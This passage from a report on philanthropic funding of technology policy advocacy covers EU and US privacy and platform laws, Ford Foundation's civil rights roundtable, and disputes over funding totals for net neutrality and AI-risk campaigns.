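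Several older state laws are also getting stricter, contrary to what Ozer's history would suggest. Delaware's law, which EPIC graded C-, will apply from January 2027 to businesses that handle the data of 10,000 residents, down from 35,000, and will set tighter limits on collecting sensitive data. Connecticut, Maryland, New Hampshire and Virginia have also amended their laws. Weak federal privacy rules stayed weak for fifty years, but weak state laws may be easier to strengthen because legislatures can return to them every session.

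The companies now want Congress to replace all of these laws with one national standard. *The State of Privacy* (Johnson, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that the patchwork of state laws cannot work in the long run. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) finds that the state laws have more in common than their number suggests. The SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill introduced in April 2026, would set a single national rule. At a June hearing, Democrats and privacy advocates objected that federal law should not override stronger state protections (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP called the chance of a broad federal law by the end of the year "vanishingly small".

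## What platform accountability campaigns changed

Campaigns against the large platforms have changed more law in Europe than in the United States, although some of the same donors paid for both. In 2021, European and American groups asked for a ban on "surveillance advertising", which uses personal data to choose the adverts each person sees. The European Union wrote part of that ban into its Digital Services Act the next year. A similar bill in Congress never reached a vote.

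| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| EU limits on targeted advertising (DSA, 2022) | In force |
| UK design code for children's data (2020) | In force |
| California's copy of the UK code (2022) | Judges blocked it in 2023 and again in 2025 |
| US Kids Online Safety Act | Not law. The Senate passed it in 2024; in 2026 the House passed its own version and a Senate committee approved another |
| US antitrust cases against Google and Meta | Google lost its advertising case in 2025; Meta won |
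| Platforms' own rules on hate speech | Voluntary, and companies have dropped many of them |

### Europe's limits on targeted advertising

The American campaign began slightly earlier, in March 2021, when a coalition that included the advocacy group Accountable Tech issued a statement, reproduced by Common Dreams (2021), saying that its members favoured different policies but agreed on this one. In June the Consumer Federation of America (2021) and other groups asked for a ban in the DSA and a federal privacy law in the United States.

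People vs Big Tech, a European network of campaign groups, formed that summer. *The People's Declaration* (People vs Big Tech, 2021) had 34 signatories and called for an end to surveillance advertising, user control over the algorithms that choose what people see, and audits that companies could not game. By December, 113 organisations from 23 EU countries and the UK had signed, according to the network's *We, the people, demand technology that serves us*.

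The Europeans had a large advantage because the European Commission had published a draft of the DSA in December 2020. They only had to seek changes to that draft, while the Americans had to persuade Congress to start work on a law.

The network's website has support from Ekō, a global campaigning group, and Luminate Strategic Initiatives, an arm of the foundation Luminate, which eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar set up. In 2020 Luminate and the Sandler Foundation created Reset, a fund and advocacy group. King and Scott, who ran Luminate and Reset, list the Omidyar Network and the Skoll and Packard foundations among Reset's other backers. Reset describes using "just-in-time capital" to bring about change quickly, and leaves the building of organisations to other funders, which is close to the opposite of Helen Brunner's patient funding. This approach only works if others have already built those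 organisations, and Amnesty International and several other signatories of the declaration were decades old.

People vs Big Tech's *DSA Reactive* reported that in January 2022 the European Parliament rejected a full ban on targeted advertising but voted to stop platforms from using sensitive data to target people. The final Digital Services Act kept this restriction. Article 26, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, prohibits platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses special categories of data, such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Pinsent Masons' *'Rigid' guidelines impact online platform advertising* reports that, according to EU data protection authorities' guidelines, even explicit consent does not lift the ban. This goes beyond notice and choice, because European privacy law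 otherwise lets companies use such data with explicit consent.

Article 28 bans adverts based on profiling when a platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. According to the text reproduced by EdLaw, platforms do not have to collect more data to find out, so the ban requires less of those that know little about their users' ages. Campaigners won less on their other demands. The largest platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but they need not make it the default. They must also undergo a yearly independent audit, but they choose and pay the auditor.

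The network also wanted a right of appeal for people who report abuse when the platform does nothing. The Parliament's version left this out. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union (2022), gives those people the same right to complain as users whose posts a platform removes. But member states' governments had already backed that right, and the campaigners were asking them to keep supporting it.

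### How much credit the campaign deserves

The network says it won the ban on using sensitive data. Catherine Miller, who directed the pooled European Artificial Intelligence Fund, wrote in Alliance magazine that the fund had "along with others" helped to secure the limits. King and Scott list the DSA among the laws whose passage Reset supported. All of these sources had a stake in how much credit the campaigns received.

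Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024), in *Platform lobbying*, are more cautious. They doubt that anyone could isolate one group's effect on the text, because the Commission's consultation drew responses from 2,863 parties and much of the final bargaining took place in private. They could, however, document the companies' lobbying effort, using lobbying registers and documents released under freedom of information laws. In 2022 Meta had the equivalent of 17 full-time lobbyists and an €8 million budget for EU lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft funded Allied for Startups, which commissioned research against limits on targeted advertising.

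The best evidence of the campaign's influence is that the ban was not in the Commission's draft, which only required platforms to disclose who was behind an advert and why a user was seeing it. The ban was added later, while the groups were lobbying and despite heavy spending against it. But in October 2020, before the draft and months before the network formed, the Parliament had already asked the Commission to consider phasing out targeted advertising altogether. The campaign probably helped a demand that already had support survive in a narrower form.

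The groups' contribution is easier to see in enforcement. The DSA requires large platforms to publish a searchable archive of their adverts. AI Forensics, a European research group, used X's archive to find major brands and public bodies apparently targeting people by political opinion and other sensitive traits. It and eight other groups filed a complaint, which AI Forensics published as *Joint Statement against X's Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025). Regulators rarely have the staff to look for such cases themselves. Foundations pay for some of this work through Civitates, another pooled fund, which has focused on how EU countries apply the law, according to its *Grantee Spotlight*.

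The Commission has begun to use its powers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failings in that same advert archive. It has also pressed platforms over users' right to appeal, and can fine them up to 6 percent of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

The advertising ban is vulnerable, however, because it takes its definitions of profiling and sensitive data from the GDPR. Narrowing those definitions would reduce what the ban covers, even if the DSA stayed the same. Funders have reason to watch for this. The European AI & Society Fund's *EAISF Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026) describes the Commission's late-2025 proposals to simplify its technology laws as starting to undo hard-won safeguards.

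### A British code and its Californian copy

5Rights, a British charity for children's rights online and a signatory of the declaration, had already won a law of its own. In 2018 its founder, Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, secured an amendment to the UK's data protection bill that required the privacy regulator to write a code for services children are likely to use. The Age Appropriate Design Code has 15 standards, including that services should set children's accounts to high privacy by default, switch off location tracking, and not nudge children into giving up more data.

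Companies had until September 2021 to comply. That summer Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default, TikTok stopped sending notifications to teenagers late at night, and YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s. The companies made these changes well beyond Britain and mostly did not credit the code, but the timing suggests the code played a part. Few campaigns can copy the method, because few charities have a founder who sits in the legislature.

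5Rights then co-sponsored a similar bill in California, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect, and a federal judge blocked it in September 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court upheld the block on one central part, a duty to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material, and sent the rest back to the judge. The judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025.

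### Why the same rule survives in one place and falls in the other

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including speech by companies. If a law regulates material based on its content, or makes a company give its opinion of that material, judges usually apply "strict scrutiny". The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass. In California, the appeals court objected that the state was making companies judge what might harm children and then act as its censors.

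The First Amendment gives targeted advertising some protection too. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing, because the law singled out marketing and the companies doing it. An American law modeled on Article 26 would have to be consistent with that ruling.

European law also protects free expression, but it lets legislators limit rights when the limits are necessary and proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes data protection a right as well, so judges weigh the two rights against each other. The US Constitution gives people no comparable data protection right against private companies.

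Timing widens the gap. American judges often suspend a law that probably violates free speech until the case ends, as happened in California. In the EU, Amazon at first won a suspension of its duty to publish an advert archive, but a higher judge reversed it in March 2024, so Amazon had to comply while its challenge continued.

Transparency rules show the difference. The DSA makes platforms publish regular reports on what they remove and why. California passed a law in 2022 requiring reports on how platforms define and handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X sued, and in September 2024 an appeals court held that the state was probably forcing companies to speak on controversial subjects. The European reports are mostly counts, while the California law required companies to take a position on contested categories, so a plainer American law might have survived.

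American advocates can therefore still pursue laws to protect children online. The 2024 ruling on the design code did not strike down its rules on default privacy settings or location data, which govern how companies use data, not what children read. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. Campaigners who want a lasting law should probably focus it on data rather than harmful content, even though harmful content alarms parents and legislators most.

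### Haugen and the Kids Online Safety Act

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to regulators and the press in 2021. Some showed that the company's own researchers had found Instagram harmful to some teenage girls. Funders got involved after she had decided to act. Reset guided her European tour that autumn, during which she met officials in Paris, Berlin and London and testified to lawmakers in Brussels, according to Politico's *A look at the relationship between Frances Haugen and anti-tech lobbying group* (2021). The Parliament was then settling its position on the DSA. Without this help, she would still have made headlines, but she might not have reached so many of the people drafting the law within a few weeks.

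In the United States she testified to a Senate panel chaired by Richard Blumenthal, who in February 2022 introduced the Kids Online Safety Act with the Republican Marsha Blackburn. The bill would create a "duty of care" requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to stop their design features from contributing to harms such as eating disorders. Parents whose children had died campaigned for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future opposed it, arguing that platforms afraid of liability would take down lawful material, including information for gay and transgender teenagers. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

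In June 2026 the House passed its own package, without the duty of care, by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously sent its version to the floor, leaving the two chambers to settle their differences (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Many supporters want the duty of care most, but it is also the part most likely to face the objection that defeated California's code. Almost five years after Haugen testified, her disclosures had led to large votes in both chambers but no federal law.

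### Omidyar's antitrust papers

Antitrust law avoids most of the First Amendment problem because it concerns how a company treats its rivals. It also needs no new statute, since the main US antitrust law dates from 1890. In 2019 the Omidyar Network gave $1 million to the Anti-Monopoly Fund, which Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes had helped launch and which Ford, Knight and Open Society also supported, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Anti Monopoly Money Behind Millions in New Funding to Battle Bigness* (2019). In 2020 the network published two "roadmaps" for suing Google and Facebook, by the economist Fiona Scott Morton and the lawyer David Dinielli.

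Antitrust cases usually focus on prices, so the Facebook paper had to explain how a free service can harm consumers. It argued that users got a worse service, with more adverts and less privacy, and that Facebook could impose this because it had bought possible rivals, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Google paper covered online advertising. Google ran the tool that publishers use to sell space, tools that advertisers use to buy it, and the exchange where the two meet, so it could steer business to itself and keep a larger cut.

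Government lawyers later made broadly similar arguments in court. In April 2025 a judge found that Google had illegally monopolised two of these advertising markets. In November another judge rejected the case against Meta, finding that it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. Both investigations began in 2019, before the papers appeared, so the papers can at most have sharpened the arguments.

Omidyar's attempt to change the antitrust statutes failed. According to InfluenceWatch, a site run by the Capital Research Center, he and the advocacy arm of Hughes's group funded the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned for bills to stop platforms favouring their own products. The main bill cleared a Senate committee in 2022 but never reached the floor.

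### Two sets of principles for the same companies

American law allows most hate speech, so advocates who wanted less of it online had to ask the companies to act. In 2018 two coalitions made separate requests of the companies. The Santa Clara Principles called for due process, asking companies to publish figures on what they remove, notify users of action against them, and let users appeal. Change the Terms called on companies to ban "hateful activities", such as threats and harassment aimed at people because of their race, religion or sexual orientation, and to close the accounts of those responsible.

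A company could have adopted both the Santa Clara and Change the Terms lists. Moy points out that nothing in either list rules out the other, and that Change the Terms also asked for appeals and transparency. Yet no organisation appears among the main signatories of both. Internet policy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology backed Santa Clara, while civil rights groups such as Color Of Change and Muslim Advocates backed Change the Terms. This split has a longer history in the field. Moy found only two public documents in which a supporter of one list criticised the other. Companies never faced one demand from the whole field, and the advocates never worked out which of their differences mattered.

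The DSA requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions, allow appeals and publish figures. These requirements are close to the Santa Clara demands, but the similarity does not show that European legislators took them from the principles. Legislators could leave out most of what Change the Terms wanted because many EU countries already treat serious hate speech as a crime, so the DSA needed only a procedure for reporting illegal posts.

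In the United States, companies remained free to ignore both lists. Meta, Twitter and YouTube removed 17 policies against harmful content between 2022 and 2023, by Free Press's count. Twitter dissolved its safety advisory council soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Although a single list would have been harder for companies to ignore in 2018, Musk would still not have been obliged to follow it in 2022.

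### What Democracy Fund's grantees learned

By October 2022 many American groups had given up on the companies. Democracy Fund, a foundation that Omidyar also started, hired the consultancy ORS Impact to hold five conversations with grantees about how they adapt when power changes hands in Washington. Its *2022 Learning Conversations* (2022) reports the findings. The grantees may have softened their answers because they were talking to their funder's consultants, but several admitted mistakes.

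One group had worked closely with platforms during Trump's first term and won marginal changes, which more senior executives then undercut. Another had spent four months seeking meetings at the White House, assuming that Democratic senators would support whomever the president nominated. Meanwhile, opponents lobbied moderate Democrats, and the group "got out-organized". This account fits the case of Gigi Sohn, Biden's nominee for the FCC's fifth seat, who withdrew in March 2023 after a long fight. Without a fifth member the Democrats had no majority, which helps explain why the FCC did not restore net neutrality until 2024.

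On antitrust, grantees concluded that a single funder could not get a campaign "over the finish line" alone. They wanted funders to coordinate and to stop shifting money to each new topic through one-year grants. Some grantees had received large sums after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 but lacked the staff or systems to use them well.

Most grantees had moved toward regulators, where, as one noted, they needed only three votes out of five. They were hopeful about the Federal Trade Commission, which had just started work on rules for commercial surveillance, and about Alvaro Bedoya, a new commissioner whom one grantee called "one of us". The commission never finished those rules, and Trump dismissed Bedoya in March 2025.

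Their other plan was to work in the states, partly because California's net neutrality law had survived in court. Funders have since supported state work. In September 2025 the Ford Foundation approved $450,000 for Reset's American arm to work on legal strategies, research and networks of state advocates until July 2027. NetChoice challenges state platform laws more often than other laws, so how the bills are drafted may matter as much as how many states pass them.

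## Did funders decide which harms got attention?

The civil rights groups and internet policy groups that made separate demands of the platforms in 2018 came from different traditions. In the 1960s and 1970s, many Americans campaigning over communications law wanted broadcasters to treat Black people and other excluded groups fairly. By the late 1990s, the most prominent groups mostly wanted to stop governments from interfering with people online. For the next fifteen years, many people in Washington worked full-time against censorship and government surveillance, but few did so against discrimination by software.

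Funders could have influenced which harms got attention in three ways. They could have chosen groups that already shared their priorities, so some groups grew and others didn't, without anyone changing their mind. They could have led groups to change their priorities, either by attaching conditions to grants or because groups guessed what would win the next one. Or they could have stopped funding groups, which then closed with nobody taking over their work. The evidence is strongest for closures. There are some signs that funders chose groups by outlook, and very few from recent decades that they led groups to change their priorities.

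### A television station in Mississippi

In 1955 the television station WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, cut off a network programme while Thurgood Marshall, the top lawyer of the civil rights organisation NAACP, was speaking about race. Viewers saw a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". About 45 percent of the people in the station's main service area were Black. The NAACP complained to the FCC, which renewed the station's licence anyway.

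Martin Luther King Jr. had asked church leaders to do something about Southern broadcasters. Everett Parker, who ran the communications office of the United Church of Christ, took up the cause, and the church argued that WLBT had broken its legal duty to serve the public interest. The FCC disagreed, but in 1969 a federal court threw out the licence. The church's racial justice fund and some small foundation grants paid for the case, as Moy recounts. The NAACP had started complaining about the station years earlier, so the foundations were backing a cause that the civil rights movement had already chosen.

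The ruling gave audiences a say in who held a licence, and many new groups formed to use it. They and others brought 68 licence challenges in 1972, up from two in 1969. During the 1970s the NAACP, the National Organization for Women and the National Black Media Coalition were among the ten public-interest organisations that testified most on communications policy.

Growth then slowed, and in 1984 Peter Broderick, a consultant to foundations who had interviewed people in the field, gave four reasons. Ford and other major funders had stopped supporting the work, businesses were lobbying harder, computers were changing the technology, and regulators were dropping rules, which left advocates with fewer proceedings to join.

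These causes are hard to separate. A foundation has less reason to pay for licence challenges once the regulator loses interest in the rules, so Ford may have left partly because of deregulation. Moy adds that conservative groups began campaigning in the 1980s against liberal bias and immorality on television. People who defend programmes against such pressure tend to argue for free expression, so some advocates may have been moving toward individual rights before the web existed, without any funder's encouragement.

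### The turn to individual liberty

In January 1994, less than a year after the web's public launch, a coalition of more than 70 media, library, consumer and disability organisations told the federal government that the new networks should provide meaningful access for "all segments of our pluralistic society". Over the next few years, many of the older media groups closed and new groups devoted to the internet opened. EPIC described its purpose as drawing attention to "emerging civil liberties issues", and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation described theirs in similar terms.

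Several of the causes Moy gives for this turn have nothing to do with foundations. Anyone could publish online, which weakened the old case for regulation. A community group could challenge the licence of its local station, but internet policy was made nationally, which favoured Washington groups with technical staff. In 1996 Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which tried to keep indecent online material from minors. Opposing it united internet activists more than any other issue had, and the new field won its first great victory, over government censorship, when the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent material in 1997.

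These causes explain why the new groups cared about liberty, but not why the older ones didn't survive alongside them. Media Access Project, one of the law groups formed after the WLBT case, adapted to the internet and worked with the newcomers. Its report for 2002 still listed minority and female ownership of stations among its goals. It closed ten years later because, its leader said, it could "not raise enough money to maintain operations".

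Moy also compares how often the two groups testified before Congress. Between 1996 and 2012, Media Access Project testified at one hearing with "internet" in its title, while CDT testified at eight. The count probably understates Media Access Project's influence, because hearings on its traditional subjects, broadcasting and media ownership, would rarely have "internet" in the title. Committees also choose their own witnesses, so the gap shows which group legislators wanted to hear from and is only indirect evidence of which one funders preferred.

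The closure is better evidence, though it doesn't show that funders objected to the group's civil rights aims. They may have thought broadcasting mattered less than it used to. Either way, one fewer organisation was pressing for minority ownership. Some of the group's expertise survived. Harold Feld, who testified for Media Access Project at its one internet hearing in 2006, was a senior vice president of Public Knowledge by 2018.

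Katharina Kopp's 1997 University of Pennsylvania dissertation, on how the Ford and Markle foundations influenced the FCC, examines whether foundations also picked the newer groups for their outlook. Moy notes that Kopp asked whether the values behind the foundations' work had moved from "equality, fairness, community, diversity and participation" to "freedom and efficiency". Most of the internet groups were only a few years old when Kopp was writing, so such a shift would have come early enough for foundations to have favoured the newer groups over ones like Media Access Project.

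Markle's history shows how much can depend on one person at a foundation. When Lloyd Morrisett became its president in 1969, he immediately switched its programme from medical research to communications policy. *Communications Policy in the Era of Choice and Convergence*, an essay on his presidency, describes a period when new technology promised consumers more choice if officials reversed policies that had held back competition. That view is close to what Kopp meant by freedom and efficiency. But economists and officials had also turned against heavy regulation by then, so a foundation that moved in this direction may have been following a wider shift in opinion.

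Privacy groups also got money from court settlements. When a company settles a lawsuit brought on behalf of millions of people, each person's share can be too small to be worth paying out, and a judge may let the money go to charities working on the same problem. Facebook's Beacon feature showed users' friends their activity on other websites, including their purchases. After users sued, Facebook agreed to fund a new privacy foundation, and Facebook's director of public policy got one of the three seats on its first board.

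Settlements like this one could shift the field toward individual rights, because the charities have to work on the harm that the lawsuit was about, and people could sue over exposed personal data well before anyone was suing over biased algorithms. This is an inference from how settlements work, not evidence that any group changed its priorities to get the money.

### When funders change a group's purpose

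The clearest example of a funder deciding which harms got attention dates from the 1930s. Barker's *The Liberal Foundations of Media Reform?* retells it from the work of the historian Robert McChesney. In 1930, educators who opposed commercial control of radio set up the National Committee on Education by Radio, with $200,000 over five years from the Payne Fund. They had lost by 1934, when Congress passed the Communications Act. A congressman then warned the Payne Fund that it might be "in some danger" if it kept paying the committee. The fund offered a smaller grant on condition that the committee cooperate with the broadcasters it had been fighting. In January 1936 the committee accepted $15,000 over two years, less than a fifth of its previous yearly funding.

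In this case the pressure started with politicians, and the fund passed it on. Two other donors, John D. Rockefeller Jr. and the Carnegie Corporation, got a similar result without asking anyone to change, by funding a rival council of educators that had favoured working with the commercial networks from the start.

Barker argues that Ford and similar foundations still tame protest movements, mainly by funding moderates. The claim is hard to test because Barker also says foundations fund radicals to monitor them and improve their own image, so a grant to anyone would fit the theory. Barker's examples also suggest that Ford did not fund only groups devoted to individual liberty. In 2005, in the middle of the civil-liberties period, Ford was supporting a Media Justice Fund that paid for grassroots advocacy.

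In *The Labor of Digital Privacy Advocacy in the Era of Big Tech*, Holt and Parks (2021) draw on December 2018 interviews with ten staff members at six Washington organisations, and on conversations with five outside experts. They looked for "advocacy capture", in which a public-interest group adopts its funders' priorities over those of its community. They saw no sign of it, although several groups took money from companies they criticised. Companies provided 43 percent of CDT's revenue, and Public Knowledge capped each corporate donor's contribution at 5 to 10 percent of its budget.

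This is somewhat reassuring, but employees are unlikely to tell a researcher that donors choose their priorities, and may not notice if it happens gradually. The study also interviewed only people at surviving groups. Media Access Project had closed six years earlier, so if funders shaped the field by letting groups like it close, the interviews would not show it.

The interviews do show that scandals and politics influenced advocates' agendas. Advocates told Holt and Parks that they had to respond to scandals such as Cambridge Analytica or risk looking irrelevant. In 2017 Congress cancelled the FCC's new privacy rules for internet providers, and Feld said that advocates then gave up on the agency and looked to legislation. According to Waldman, Congress also shaped what advocates proposed for the failed federal privacy bill of 2022.

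A new leader can also change priorities. Alexandra Reeve Givens took over CDT in 2020 and expanded its work on how technology treats disabled people. She had a personal reason, as her father, the actor Christopher Reeve, had been paralysed in an accident. In *How A.I. Could Hurt Your Cause*, a 2023 interview in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, she said that disability, age discrimination and LGBTQ rights had often been secondary concerns in technology policy. She also said that only a small set of funders paid attention to the field, though she has an interest in attracting more because CDT gets nearly half its money from foundations.

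### Ford brings its grantees together

In the 2000s some long-established civil rights organisations opposed net neutrality rules, partly because they worried the rules would discourage companies from building networks in poorer areas. Media justice groups and newer racial justice groups wanted the rules. The Ford Foundation was funding organisations on both sides, and its *Lessons from Ford’s efforts to strengthen collaboration in civil rights* describes the battle as sometimes "ugly". In 2011 the foundation set up a regular meeting for these groups, now called the Civil Rights, Technology, and Privacy Table.

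Another account of the same project, Ford Foundation's *Lessons from the Table*, does not mention the net neutrality dispute. It says that Ford had become worried that automated systems were making unaccountable decisions about jobs, credit and housing, and that few groups had the expertise to respond. Many of its grantees had noticed the same threat. Both motives may be genuine, but the other account shows Ford settling a quarrel among its grantees, while this one shows it directing them toward a neglected harm.

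The roundtable began with ten organisations, four from civil rights and six from media justice or technology policy. They met monthly in Washington, hosted by the education fund of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition to which all the older civil rights members already belonged. Ford started them on two issues they could agree on, unexpectedly large phone bills and the high price of calls from prison. Members helped a polling firm design questions and travelled together to watch focus groups in three cities. In 2012 they went on a retreat in rural Maine.

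Members could disagree, because Ford had organised the group as a forum rather than a coalition that speaks with one voice. Over time they took more control of the choice of subjects. Anyone could propose a topic and lead a working group on it, and by 2019 there were 13 working groups, on subjects from facial recognition to the census. Ford still decided who received the money that made taking part possible, including travel grants, and some members would have found it awkward to refuse an invitation from their funder.

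In 2017, when membership had passed 30, Ford commissioned an evaluation. According to the Ford Foundation, the evaluation found that building trust between former opponents had reduced tension and led to joint work that won changes from regulators and companies. Trust came more from working together than from trust-building exercises. Members also valued the consultants Ford paid for, who supplied data and technical knowledge that most groups lacked the time or skill to produce.

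The Ford Foundation acknowledges several problems with the roundtable. Some members thought it was spreading itself too thin. The monthly meetings became less useful as the work moved to the small groups. Turnover made it harder to keep a racial balance, and grassroots groups disliked the focus on legal detail. Attending took a lot of staff time, especially for small organisations and those far from Washington. Ford also concluded that such a varied group could agree on principles and publish reports, but probably could not run a campaign for a new law.

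Ford's list of achievements deserves some skepticism because the foundation was judging its own project. Ford credits the roundtable with helping persuade Facebook to address advertisers' use of ethnic data in housing, job and credit adverts. But ProPublica had exposed the practice in 2016, and Facebook then faced a series of lawsuits and complaints, which it settled in 2019. The roundtable also helped win a 2015 FCC limit on the price of prison calls, which a court struck down two years later. The list includes no agreement on net neutrality, the dispute that, by one of Ford's accounts, prompted the meetings.

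### The 2014 civil rights principles

The roundtable's best-known product is the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*, which 14 organisations released on 27 February 2014. The organisations called for an end to high-tech profiling, fairness in automated decisions, constitutional protections, individual control of personal information, and protection from inaccurate data. Their supporting material cited a car insurer that charged people more for driving late at night, which penalised night-shift workers, and a government system for checking whether people could legally work that made more mistakes about some minorities.

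The timing was good because the White House had begun a review of big data and privacy in January, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. Color Of Change, one of the signatories, complained that officials had consulted the technology industry and civil liberties groups but not civil rights advocates. The signatories then met the officials running the review and asked, among other things, for federal agencies to gain more expertise on technology and civil rights.

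The White House published its report in May, about two months after the advocates met officials. It warned that analysing big data could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in areas such as housing, credit and employment, and it recommended that civil rights and consumer agencies build up their technical expertise. The recommendations matched what the advocates had requested, which is good evidence of influence. It is stronger than most of the evidence for the net neutrality campaign's influence, because the officials had apparently not been talking to civil rights groups before.

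Moy attended those meetings and worked for the coalition, so she has a stake in this account. People outside the coalition were also raising the idea. In August 2013 the head of the Federal Trade Commission had urged companies to ask whether their use of data could cause unlawful discrimination, and the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had shown that searches for names associated with Black people were more likely to bring up adverts suggesting an arrest record. The report only made recommendations, and when the Federal Trade Commission published its own findings in 2016, it advised companies to learn the discrimination laws that already applied to them.

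Other advocates took longer to come round. In 2015 a coalition of privacy groups criticised the White House's draft privacy bill in a letter that Moy helped write, which did not mention civil rights. By early 2019, however, 43 organisations had endorsed the principles in a letter to congressional leaders, and the federal bill that nearly passed in 2022 included protection against discrimination.

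The roundtable contributed to the original document. Every signatory Moy names appears in Ford's lists of roundtable members, either itself or through a sister organisation, and these signatories include eight of the ten founding members. Three prominent internet groups that stayed out in 2014 allow a rough test of whether attending the meetings changed minds.

| Organisation | Roundtable member? | Signed in 2014? | Endorsed by 2019? |
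|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes, joined after 2011 | No | Yes |
| EPIC | Not on Ford's list | No | Yes |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Yes, joined after 2011 | No | No |

EPIC came round even though it wasn't a member of the roundtable, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation took part but never signed. Something besides Ford's meetings must have been changing minds, and the obvious candidate is the killings of Black people that drew national protest from 2013 onward. Three cases can't settle this, though, and EPIC was working with roundtable members on other projects. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's refusal also suggests that a group with a firm view of its own purpose could take part in a funder's project without giving up that view.

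Ford began the meetings two years before the date Moy gives for the field's return to civil rights, as one would expect if funders set the agenda. But Ford was also responding to grantees who had already noticed the problem. Civil rights groups already opposed discrimination, but they mostly lacked technical help and regular contact with the groups that knew how to write technology policy. Ford supplied both.

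Civil rights organisations such as the NAACP now have staff who work on technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so some of this capacity may last without the meetings. The meetings still needed a funder, and in April 2021 the Ford Foundation approved $400,000 to support them for two more years. Advocates who depended on Ford in the 1970s lost its support when it moved on to other work.

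## Does the source of the money discredit a campaign?

Critics of the campaigns on net neutrality and AI risk often argue that a few rich donors paid for what looks like public concern, usually citing a very large total. The money is real, but most of it paid for things other than the campaigns. A stronger objection is that donors may have their own interests in the outcome, and the groups they fund may then be reluctant to oppose them.

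### What the $196 million counted

NewsBusters published the best-known figure for foundation funding of net neutrality groups, $196 million, the day before the FCC adopted its 2015 rules. The figure is the total of Ford's and Open Society's grants between 2000 and 2013 to organisations that supported net neutrality, whether or not the money was for that cause. Half of it went to four institutions: Harvard, Columbia, the ACLU and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Free Press and Public Knowledge, which did much of the work on the issue in Washington, together received $12.5 million, about 6 percent of the total.

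A month later NewsBusters wrote that the two foundations had spent the $196 million "advocating for increased Internet regulation". That description would count every grant to Harvard as part of the campaign. The same article gave a more useful figure, $71 million for groups that the FCC had cited in its rules, though this also includes money for those groups' other work.

Watchdog.org, a news site run by the conservative Franklin Center, made a narrower count, covering only Ford's grants since 2007. In an article that Lincoln Daily News republished, it reported that the more than 40 nonprofits that signed a July 2014 letter to the FCC had together received about $39 million. Adding groups such as Color Of Change brought the total to $46 million.

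| Total | Whose grants | To whom | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $196 million | Ford and Open Society | Supporters of net neutrality, universities included | 2000–2013 | $14.0 million |
| $39 million | Ford | Signatories of one 2014 letter | 2007–2014 | $4.9 million |
| $40 million | Ford | Groups working on net neutrality, by Ford's account | Ten years to 2015 | $4.0 million |

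Watchdog.org's and Ford's totals are close because both count the full value of grants to groups that had worked on the issue, and both count only Ford's grants. The match is partly luck, since one total covers about eight years and the other ten. Watchdog.org's total includes $4.8 million for the National Consumer Law Center, which works mainly on debt and other consumer problems of poor people. Without that group, Watchdog.org's yearly average falls to $4.3 million.

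The $196 million also falls to about this level. Open Society gave $82.8 million of it, which leaves $113.6 million from Ford. Without Ford's grants to the four large institutions, $61.3 million remains, or about $4.4 million a year. Ford and its critics therefore disagree mainly about whether all the money an organisation receives counts as spending on every cause it supports, and hardly at all about how much Ford gave.

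Percentages can mislead in the same way. Watchdog.org reported that Free Press got close to 60 percent of its funding from Ford. In the Federalist's *World’s Second Largest Private Foundation Denies Crony Philanthropy*, one of the same reporters got a figure of nearly 60 percent by dividing Ford's $1.4 million in grants for 2013 by the $2.4 million that Free Press spent on pay and benefits in 2012. Free Press had other costs, so Ford's share of its income was probably smaller.

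### The AI totals

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was by far the largest donor.

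By October 2026 Weiss-Blatt's total had grown to $2.879 billion, with about 71 percent, or $2 billion, from Coefficient. The total is hard to interpret because the map combines past grants, transfers, recommendations and projected commitments. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund, the fund passes it on to a research group, and the donor promises the group another $10 million for next year. Adding up every entry gives $30 million, but the group has received only $10 million.

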